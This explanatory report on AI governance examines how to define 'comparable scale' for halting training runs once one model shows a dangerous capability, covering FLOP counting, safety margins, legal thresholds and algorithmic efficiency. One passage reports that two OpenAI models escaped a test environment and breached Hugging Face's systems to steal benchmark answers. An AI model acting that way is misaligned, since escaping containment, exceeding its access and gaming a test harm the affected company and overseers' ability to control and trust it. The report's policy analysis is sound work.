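# Defining comparable scale when one AI model triggers a halt on all similar training runs

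## What a halt on training at comparable scale has to define

A scale-wide halt is a proposed safety rule for artificial intelligence (AI). Once tests show that one AI model, the trigger model, has a dangerous capability, such as skill at designing biological weapons, every developer must stop its training runs of comparable scale. "Comparable scale" is hard to define because whoever applies the rule has to identify the runs that would produce an equally dangerous model, mostly before those models exist. The task also changes from year to year as developers find ways to get the same result with less computing.

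### How developers build and use a large model

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, which produces the base model. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The capabilities of a base model and the finished product built on it can therefore differ a good deal.

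Running the finished model, called inference, also uses computing power (compute). A user can adjust how much by changing how long the model reasons or how many attempts it makes at a problem, and more of either often improves the answers.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. (FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them.) A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s, would take about 28 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times larger, would occupy the same cluster for about 116 days. Some AI laws already apply to models or developers based on FLOP counts.

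### The coordinated pausing scheme

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes one plan as the most developed pause proposal. It comes from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), and has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and pauses work on similar models.
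3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the failed model, investigates why it failed and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in what makes developers comply: public pressure, a contract with each other, a single auditor that they all sign with, or a law. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising and think the law should eventually require pausing.

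Scale becomes relevant at step 3, when the other developers have to pause developing and deploying models similar to the one that failed, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and hold back publication of related research. For the developer of the failed model, "development" covers current and scheduled training runs, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The authors think developers should arguably stop doing the related research as well, but are less certain of that.

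Alaga and Schuett name architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria for deciding whether models are similar, but say that measures and thresholds for similarity are "beyond the scope" of the paper. They repeat this when discussing other developers' obligations. The scheme therefore has no measure of scale, such as a FLOP figure or a ratio to the failed model, and does not rank the four criteria. It applies only to frontier models, but the definition of a frontier model is also unquantified. Such a model must be close to or above the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and differ from other models in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities.

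The choice of criterion can change which training runs a halt covers. Suppose two developers train models of identical size and architecture, but one uses ten times as much data. A halt based on model size would treat the two runs alike, but a halt based on compute could cover only one, because their compute differs by roughly a factor of ten.

The paper extends the pause to similar models so that the same or similar dangerous capabilities do not emerge elsewhere, and this reason is more useful than the list. On that reading, calling a run "similar" is a forecast that it would reach the trigger model's capability, and a definition of scale should be judged by how well it predicts which runs would do so.

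### The lower edge and the two errors

If the rule measures scale in training compute, the halt covers a range of run sizes, called the compute band. The band has no upper limit, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Alaga and Schuett put preventing further scaling first among the benefits of a pause, arguing that scaling up a dangerous model would probably make it more dangerous. An upper limit would undermine this purpose by exempting the largest runs.

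That leaves the lower edge, the smallest run that the halt covers. A rule can tie it to the trigger model's own size, C, by a margin, k:

lower edge = C / k

If the trigger model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, the halt covers every run of 10^25 FLOP or more when k = 10, but only runs of 10^26 FLOP or more when k = 1.

Wherever the edge is set, the rule can halt a harmless run, meaning one that would never have reached the trigger model's capability, or miss a run that does reach it. Raising k lowers the edge, so the halt misses fewer dangerous runs but stops more harmless ones.

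No value of k removes both errors if the measure is poor. Suppose two developers are each training at 5 × 10^25 FLOP when a model trained with 10^26 FLOP triggers a halt. One uses the best current methods and would reach the dangerous capability with half the trigger model's compute. The other uses older methods and would fall well short. A rule based only on compute must treat the two runs alike. With k = 1 it misses the dangerous run, and with k = 10 it stops both runs, although one is harmless. Changing k only trades one error for the other, so reducing both requires a measure that differs between the two runs.

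The errors also harm different people. A needless halt hurts the developer, and Alaga and Schuett expect that a pause could cost a company millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. Missing even one run may harm the public. They warn that under voluntary pausing, a single developer who stays out might cause severe harm. A participating developer whose run falls just under the lower edge of comparable scale poses much the same problem.

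They discuss this tension for the trigger. They want a very high bar for failing a test, because a pause is so intrusive, but they also insist on avoiding false negatives. They don't settle how to balance the two. Setting the lower edge of comparable scale requires striking the same balance again.

Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its rivals, and that developers who lag behind might want one so they can catch up. Which tactic would work depends on where the edge sits. If it is just below the leader's run, the leader stops while smaller rivals carry on, but if it is much lower, the rivals stop too. That is a good reason to fix k in advance, before anyone knows whose model will trigger the halt.

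### Why the measure has to exist before the model does

A halt needs a definition of scale because it can't rely only on testing each model for the dangerous capability. It also has to cover scheduled runs, which have no model to test yet, and runs in progress, which have only a partly trained one. Testing a partly trained model helps somewhat, but the result can understate what the model will do after the rest of its pre-training and all of its post-training.

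Waiting for the finished model means that the dangerous model already exists. Alaga and Schuett point out that a model can pose risks before release, through internal use, a leak or theft. Testing also carries risk. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 two of its models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of an internal test environment. They then breached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

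Planned compute does not have this problem. A developer has to reserve chips before starting a run, so it has an estimate of the run's size on the first day, and an outsider with access can compare that estimate with the hardware in use. The main rival measure the labs have proposed is pre-training loss (a base model's average error in predicting unseen text), which can't be measured until a model is at least partly trained.

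The weakness of compute as a forecast is that its meaning drifts. Algorithmic efficiency is the term for how little training compute a given method and dataset need to reach a given capability, and it improves as researchers find better methods and better data. For instance:

Year 0: reaching the capability takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP.  
Year 1: reaching the same capability takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The efficiency rate, g, is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. Here g is 3, chosen only for illustration. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP triggers a halt in year 0 and the band's lower edge stays at that size, by year 1 a developer can train an equally dangerous model with a third of the compute and stay below the band.

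The halt does not necessarily stop this drift. Alaga and Schuett describe developers who can train only small models during a pause and put their effort into fine-tuning and new techniques. Once the pause ends and they can use large amounts of compute again, the gains could combine into a sudden jump in capability. This stored-up progress is called an overhang. The same techniques also bring runs below the edge closer to the trigger model's capability during the halt, so Alaga and Schuett's uncertainty about pausing research, as opposed to publication, matters a great deal here.

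### Where such halts stand in late 2026

No scale-wide halt is in force as of early December 2026. There has been a series of calls this year for the means to slow AI development, some of them from AI companies.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement that employees of frontier AI companies published in July. More than 1,200 of them signed it within about a day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which it says the world lacks today. It does not ask anyone to slow down now. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces endorsements from two companies. OpenAI wrote that AI development may at some point accelerate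 so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to US-led work on the tools. Anthropic said it supported the petition and cited its own research on AI systems that build their successors.

A halt is a narrower idea than pacing, and the companies' leaders have mostly avoided it. Anthropic came closest in June, when it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead quotes the company as saying that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. That list doesn't include which training runs must stop. By September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed the essay within hours. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier,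 Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable but proposes legislation to pace it.

Existing agreements are weaker. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its safety commitments as voluntary. Government action has affected particular models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, which cut off access to finished systems but did not restrict other developers' training. The closest thing to a real training halt involved only OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced it to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

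Antitrust law is partly why no group of companies has gone further. US courts ordinarily condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without hearing any justification, and Felstead argues that a formal agreement to pause risks the same treatment. A statute requiring developers to stop would largely remove that risk, but in June he saw no sign that one was imminent.

People calling for a slower pace have not settled what they would slow. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. This definition sets the limit by capability but leaves open how anyone would recognise such a system in advance. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) wrote in mid-November that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it, and warned that policymakers will choose a flawed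 mechanism if none has been worked out in detail.

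## Drawing the band in raw training operations

The simplest way to draw the compute band is to count the operations in each training run, with no adjustment for how well the developer used them. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have already based rules on this count, so there are established counting methods and several thresholds to compare.

### Counting the operations in a run

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models took more than a set number of FLOP to train, so those companies need to know how to count. The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One works from the model's design:

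C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the run's compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic for each parameter. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

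6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The formula suits large dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parameters are active for any one token, so P has to count only the active parameters. Using the total would overstate the number of operations, sometimes several times over.

The other method works from the hardware:

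C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is the share of that peak they achieve on average. The Commission applies this to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and assumes 50% utilisation:

(200,000 × 3,600) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 10^23 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP is a thousand times larger than one of 10^23 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, so 25,000 H100s at 50% utilisation would need about 94 days to complete the larger run.

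A developer can use the design formula before a run starts, because it has already chosen P and D. An inspector who can see the data centre but not the model has to use the hardware formula, whose least reliable input is U. If the inspector assumes 50% utilisation and actual utilisation is 30%, the estimate will be two-thirds too high.

The inspector also needs to know the number format. Chips do more operations per second with less precise numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. In a comment on the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the speed-up from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips, compared with the usual 2 times on older chips. Two runs could therefore use the same Rubin chips for the same time and differ more than fourfold in FLOP.

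### What the count includes

To decide whether a model crosses the threshold for the Act's strictest duties, the Commission counts as training compute everything that helped to make the model capable, not only the operations that adjusted its parameters. Pre-training and fine-tuning both count. So does generating synthetic data (training data that a model writes), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If a developer builds a model by merging others, the compute used to train those others counts too.

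The Commission leaves out compute used only to test the model, and compute that helped only by teaching the developer's staff something, such as exploratory research or a failed synthetic-data experiment. It also leaves out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

The annex has no explicit rule on failed training runs, but its general principle suggests one. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy shaped the final model and should count. If the developer abandons a run and uses none of its parameters, all that remains is what the staff learned, so the compute should not count.

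The Commission's exclusion for distillation would be dangerous to copy into a halt. When a developer distils a model by training a smaller one to imitate it, the Commission does not count the compute that trained the larger model. The trigger model and its peers would already exist during a halt, so a developer could distil one of them into a small model that retains much of its capability and report a FLOP count far below the band's lower edge.

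The Commission's broad count is also disputed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually added only about 1% to the total.

### The margin

If the trigger model was trained with C* FLOP, the simplest band halts every run of at least C*/k FLOP, where k is the safety margin. Setting k to exactly 1 is unsafe because of three kinds of uncertainty, and the size of each can be roughly estimated.

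Counting error is the smallest of these. The Commission accepts a developer's compute estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30%. Suppose the trigger model's true compute is 0.7 times its reported figure, and a rival's is 1.3 times its reported figure. The two runs could then have used the same compute even though the rival reported only 54% (0.7/1.3) as much. The halt would cover the rival's run only if k were at least about 1.9.

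Developers also differ in efficiency. If the most efficient developer can reach a given capability with a third of the compute that the trigger model's developer needed, k has to rise by a further factor of three. This factor is 1 if the trigger model comes from the most efficient developer, but could be large if it comes from a much less efficient one. A rule could in principle use a different k for each developer, but that would require comparing their methods, which they keep secret.

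The remaining uncertainty is how little compute can produce the dangerous capability. A failed test shows that C* was enough, but less might have been too. The best available evidence is the last model from the same developer that passed the test. If that model used similar methods and a quarter of the compute, the capability appeared somewhere between C*/4 and C*, and a band extending a factor of four below C* covers the whole interval. Without such a predecessor, the band has no obvious lower limit.

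Taken together, these illustrative figures give:

k = 1.9 × 3 × 4 ≈ 23

For a trigger model of 10^26 FLOP, the lower edge would be about 4.4 × 10^24. Multiplying the factors assumes that all three errors reach their worst case in the same run, which is unlikely, so a regulator might reasonably choose a smaller k. But a k of 2 or 3 would cover little more than counting error and a modest gap in efficiency.

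### Limits already proposed or enacted

The compute limits in existing laws and detailed proposals are all fixed numbers rather than fractions of a trigger model's compute, and they vary enormously. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI internationally, four of which specify FLOP limits: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

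The EU's threshold has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission starts enforcing the duties with fines. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for frontier models, which carry mandatory safety duties, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A new executive order revoked a federal reporting requirement at the same level in January 2025, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

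| Rule or proposal | Training FLOP | Consequence above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | Proposed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Prohibition | Proposed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Prohibition | Proposed |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^25 | Licensing | Proposed |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | Prohibition | Proposed |
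| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety duties | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reporting to government | Revoked |

The prohibitions span a factor of 1,000. For a trigger model of 10^26 FLOP, a ban at 10^24 corresponds to k = 100, a ban at 10^25 to k = 10, and a ban at 10^27 to k = 0.1. The last would let every developer train a copy of the trigger model, or even a model with nine times its compute. It may make sense as a permanent ceiling, but it would not work as the lower edge of a scale-wide halt.

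The legal thresholds are also weak precedents, because they determine who has to report, test and take precautions, and none of them requires a run to stop. Heim and Koessler argue that, other things equal, a stricter requirement calls for a higher threshold, because applying it to a harmless model is more burdensome. By that reasoning, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would be too low for a halt.

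The draft treaty does the opposite, combining the harshest consequence with the lowest threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. Its drafters argue that nobody knows how many FLOP superintelligence would take. Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's prediction error, but they assume fixed algorithms and data, and they don't show which real abilities a given prediction error corresponds to. Because the dangerous level of compute is unknown and a mistake could be irreversible, the institute prefers to set the limit well below today's frontier. It chose 10^24 FLOP even though it did not think the frontier models of the time were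 dangerous in the relevant sense.

The institute also chose a lower limit because it thought frontier models might already be close to some dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research. It expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and better methods would by then make a 10^24 FLOP run more capable than at the time of writing. It estimates that training the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would have prohibited both runs. A run at the limit costs only around a million dollars. People could keep using models that already existed.

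The monitoring line at 10^22 FLOP has a more practical basis, which is that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not cross it by accident. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to declare their runs and get approval, and monitors would probably check that the runs used only algorithms from before the treaty. The institute describes the two limits as gambles that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with methods from before the treaty, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods developed illegally afterwards.

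The low limits therefore depend on a ban on research, which most versions of a scale-wide halt lack. Without that ban, the 10^24 line loses its safety margin over time. The institute's approach also does not try to separate dangerous runs from harmless ones. It would stop nearly all large-scale training, which is justified only if the danger is as grave and as uncertain as the institute believes.

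### Whether raw FLOP is a good enough measure

Heim and Koessler give the fullest case for training compute as a regulatory measure. Developers have their own reasons to estimate it accurately in advance, since a frontier run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. It is also hard to game, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a benchmark without making the model much worse.

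Training cost also rises with compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. A threshold at either level exempts most academics and small companies, but it will exempt fewer of them as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated that operations per dollar on machine-learning chips double every 2.1 years.

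Their claim that outsiders can verify compute is true in principle but mostly untested. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, without seeing the model. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Chips with tamper-proof operation counters would provide better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

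Undeclared runs are harder still, and a large k makes the problem worse. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips or more, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. The table shows how long sites of each size would need to complete runs at three possible lower edges, assuming 50% utilisation.

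| Chips (H100 equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 234 days | 6.4 years |
| 100 | 234 days | 6.4 years | 64 years |

A secret run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs a site that satellites would probably find, unless the builder makes some effort to hide it. A run of 10^24 FLOP could finish inside the container in under eight months. The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller runs are clearly easier to hide. Each increase in k therefore improves the rule in theory but makes it harder to enforce against anyone who cheats.

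The most important objection is that training compute may predict risk poorly. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that it is a doubtful proxy and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favours FLOP limits but cites her work for three weaknesses in them: better data and algorithms can make a smaller run more capable than a larger one, the effects of compute spent after pre-training are poorly understood, and the rules for counting compute are still ambiguous.

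Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They say compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these links is perfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. But they expect the relationship to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to respond. They also think Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only pick out models for closer examination, and what a developer must do should then depend on tests of the model itself.

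The second reply is a good defence of the EU's threshold, but it does not apply to a halt. When the EU's threshold captures a harmless model, the developer does some extra paperwork and testing. A halt stops the run before tests could clear the finished model. Heim and Koessler allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided regulators can lift them later if they prove unnecessary. A halt could meet that condition if it stopped runs provisionally and gave each developer a way to get its run released.

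The EU already has a procedure of this kind. A company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A regulator with both powers could set a moderate k for a halt and correct some of its errors case by case. Releasing harmless runs seems more workable than catching dangerous ones below the edge, because the developer has a strong incentive to produce the evidence for release. To catch a dangerous run, the regulator must first know that it exists and have some reason to suspect it.

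### What a 10^26 band would have missed

The mismatch between compute and capability became a practical concern in December 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, some far less, and that these include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The LessWrong user backslashN adds that, according to a later clarification on X, the figure includes post-training.

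A fixed band starting at 10^26 would thus have missed more than half of a leading developer's releases that year. McCandlish did not list them, but Nesov guesses that several versions of Claude Opus fell below the line, probably 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0, while Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. If so, the band would have covered the company's strongest models but not the next strongest. If one of the smaller models had failed a test for a dangerous capability, the band would not even have stopped Anthropic from training that same model again.

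A band starting at C*/k avoids that last failure because it always includes runs as large as the trigger model, but it can still miss smaller runs that use more efficient methods. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods Anthropic has developed since then cut the requirement to a third. If Fable 5.0 were the trigger model, a run of 10^26 FLOP could match it, so k would have to be at least 3 to include that run. Allowing for counting error as well raises k to nearly 6. These are one outsider's rough estimates. He earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which now looks at least three times too high for several of them.

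Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the legal threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish said that a lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend instead raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. For a halt triggered at 10^26, a lower edge of 10^25 would be much better than one of 10^26, but it might not cover every Claude model of 2026, since McCandlish gave no figure for the smallest ones.

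McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. He would keep compute as one criterion and add what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further the same day. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without slowing its research, even if no single training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Compute would remain perhaps the most important resource in AI development, but much of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The EU's rules count only part of that compute towards any one model, and they exclude exploratory research.

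## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Nesov guesses that Anthropic's newer methods need a third of the compute that Fable 5.0 took, but this covers only one company. A regulator needs the yearly efficiency rate, g, for the whole field to know how quickly a compute band goes out of date. Published estimates of g vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

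Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP triggers a halt. If the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), matching it a year later takes about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take a site with 1,000 H100 chips about two years. If g is 60, it takes about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same site could finish in 40 days. Barnett thinks that if a single consumer chip ever became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably stop being feasible.

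The two ends of that range come from studies that measured different things over different years, so the range does not show the uncertainty in a single estimate.

### How researchers estimate the rate

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, describes two ways to estimate g. One is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the compute requirement fell. The other is to assume a formula that relates compute, capability and time, and fit it to the data. Both methods require each model's training compute, capability and release date.

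Good data are scarce. Companies often keep their compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so few can be used to compare old models with new ones. Estimates based on only a few models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that implies the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. The less extreme estimates that Ho collected still range from 1.1 to 300, including error bars.

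The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less pre-training compute later models needed to predict text equally well. The compute needed halved about every eight months, or close to a threefold fall each year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. This estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because it stops before reasoning models appeared and leaves out everything developers do after pre-training.

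Two other figures seem to support it, though one may agree only by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 and an estimate of 3 from the paper *Price of Progress*. *Price of Progress* tracked what people pay to run models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, rather than the compute used to train them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, held capability fixed instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, much as chess ratings place players who have never met on one scale. They then assumed that

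capability = s × ln(compute) + q

where s is how much extra compute helps and q is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find s, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation includes four models of different sizes that share a training recipe, so differences within it should come from compute alone. The average s was 0.168. Among frontier models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so

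g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on s. If extra compute helps less, the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to better methods. The original Llama models give a g of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the confidence intervals together span 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much. They trust its estimate less than the others but had no strong reason to drop it.

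The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. This differs from how quickly better methods advance the frontier. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each level of the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that set successive records for low training compute between 2023 and 2025.

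The lines give very different rates. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 a year at one capability level and by about 30,000 at another, with a median of 16. The headline figure is an average that uses Scher's subjective weights, and it drops from 57 to 44 without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that used a lot of compute. The median stays at 16 without them, so it is the safer number. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also suggests a fast decline. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which would be a factor of about 40 a year.

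Some of this speed may be illusory, because developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks. Scher also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent savings in training compute are offset by extra compute spent on each answer. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, doubts that the method is reliable but agrees that 3 is too low for catch-up. He and Scher differed less in their forecasts than in their arguments. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and both predicted how little compute would be needed for a similar score a year later, in September 2026. Scher's central forecast implied a g of 20 and Shah's about 13.

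Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay is a rate of 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training, but it is a judgement based on the other studies, not a new measurement. As a cross-check, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train and scores far better on a test of general knowledge. This suggests a rate of 2 to 5.

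| Estimate | Held fixed | Better data | Post-training | g | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Prediction error | Included | Excluded | 3 | 25 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | Included, but not distilled models | Partly included | 6 | 15 months |
| Ho | Capability in general | Included | Included | 10 | 12 months |
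| Scher, median | Average benchmark score | Included, with distilled models | Gains included, compute mostly not | 16 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted | Average benchmark score | Included, with distilled models | Gains included, compute mostly not | 60 | 7 months |

The catch-up rate is the most relevant one for a halt, because the trigger model has already reached the dangerous capability and the risk is that someone else will match it with less compute. But followers catch up partly by learning from the leader, for instance by training on its outputs. If a halt also cut off access to the trigger model, as Alaga and Schuett propose, followers would lose some of that help, and the true rate might be lower than Scher's estimate.

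It is hard to say how much lower. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to leave out distilled models and got similar results with those models included, which suggests a small effect. But developers seldom disclose whether they used distillation, so some distilled models probably stayed in the sample both times.

For a halt today, a g of 3 looks too low. Around 10 is a reasonable starting point, provided the rule still works if g is 20 or more.

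### Better data and better methods

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho points out that the two models' designs are not different enough to explain a gain that large. Much of it may come from better training data.

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better training data accounts for most of what is counted as algorithmic progress. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages, while developers now select, clean and generate text that resembles the tasks they care about. Millidge suspects that the older Llama 2 would beat the newer Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. On this view, part of the measured progress comes from no longer using compute to learn useless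 knowledge.

If so, g depends on which capability the halt is about. Developers have worked hard on data for mathematics and programming, and the estimates rely heavily on benchmarks in those fields. The compute needed for a skill that developers neglect, or deliberately filter out of the data, could fall more slowly. It could also fall very quickly once somebody assembles the right dataset.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and methods by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered Ultra-FineWeb. They then trained models using combinations of recipes and datasets from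 different years, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

Patel and Han compared models on ten benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, because the training data varied and prediction error on a fixed text would therefore not have been a fair measure. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The data and recipe gains were mostly independent. Adding the two effects together explained 88% of the variation in scores. This matters for a halt because a developer with old methods could still become much more efficient by getting a better dataset, which regulators would miss if they judged developers only by their algorithms.

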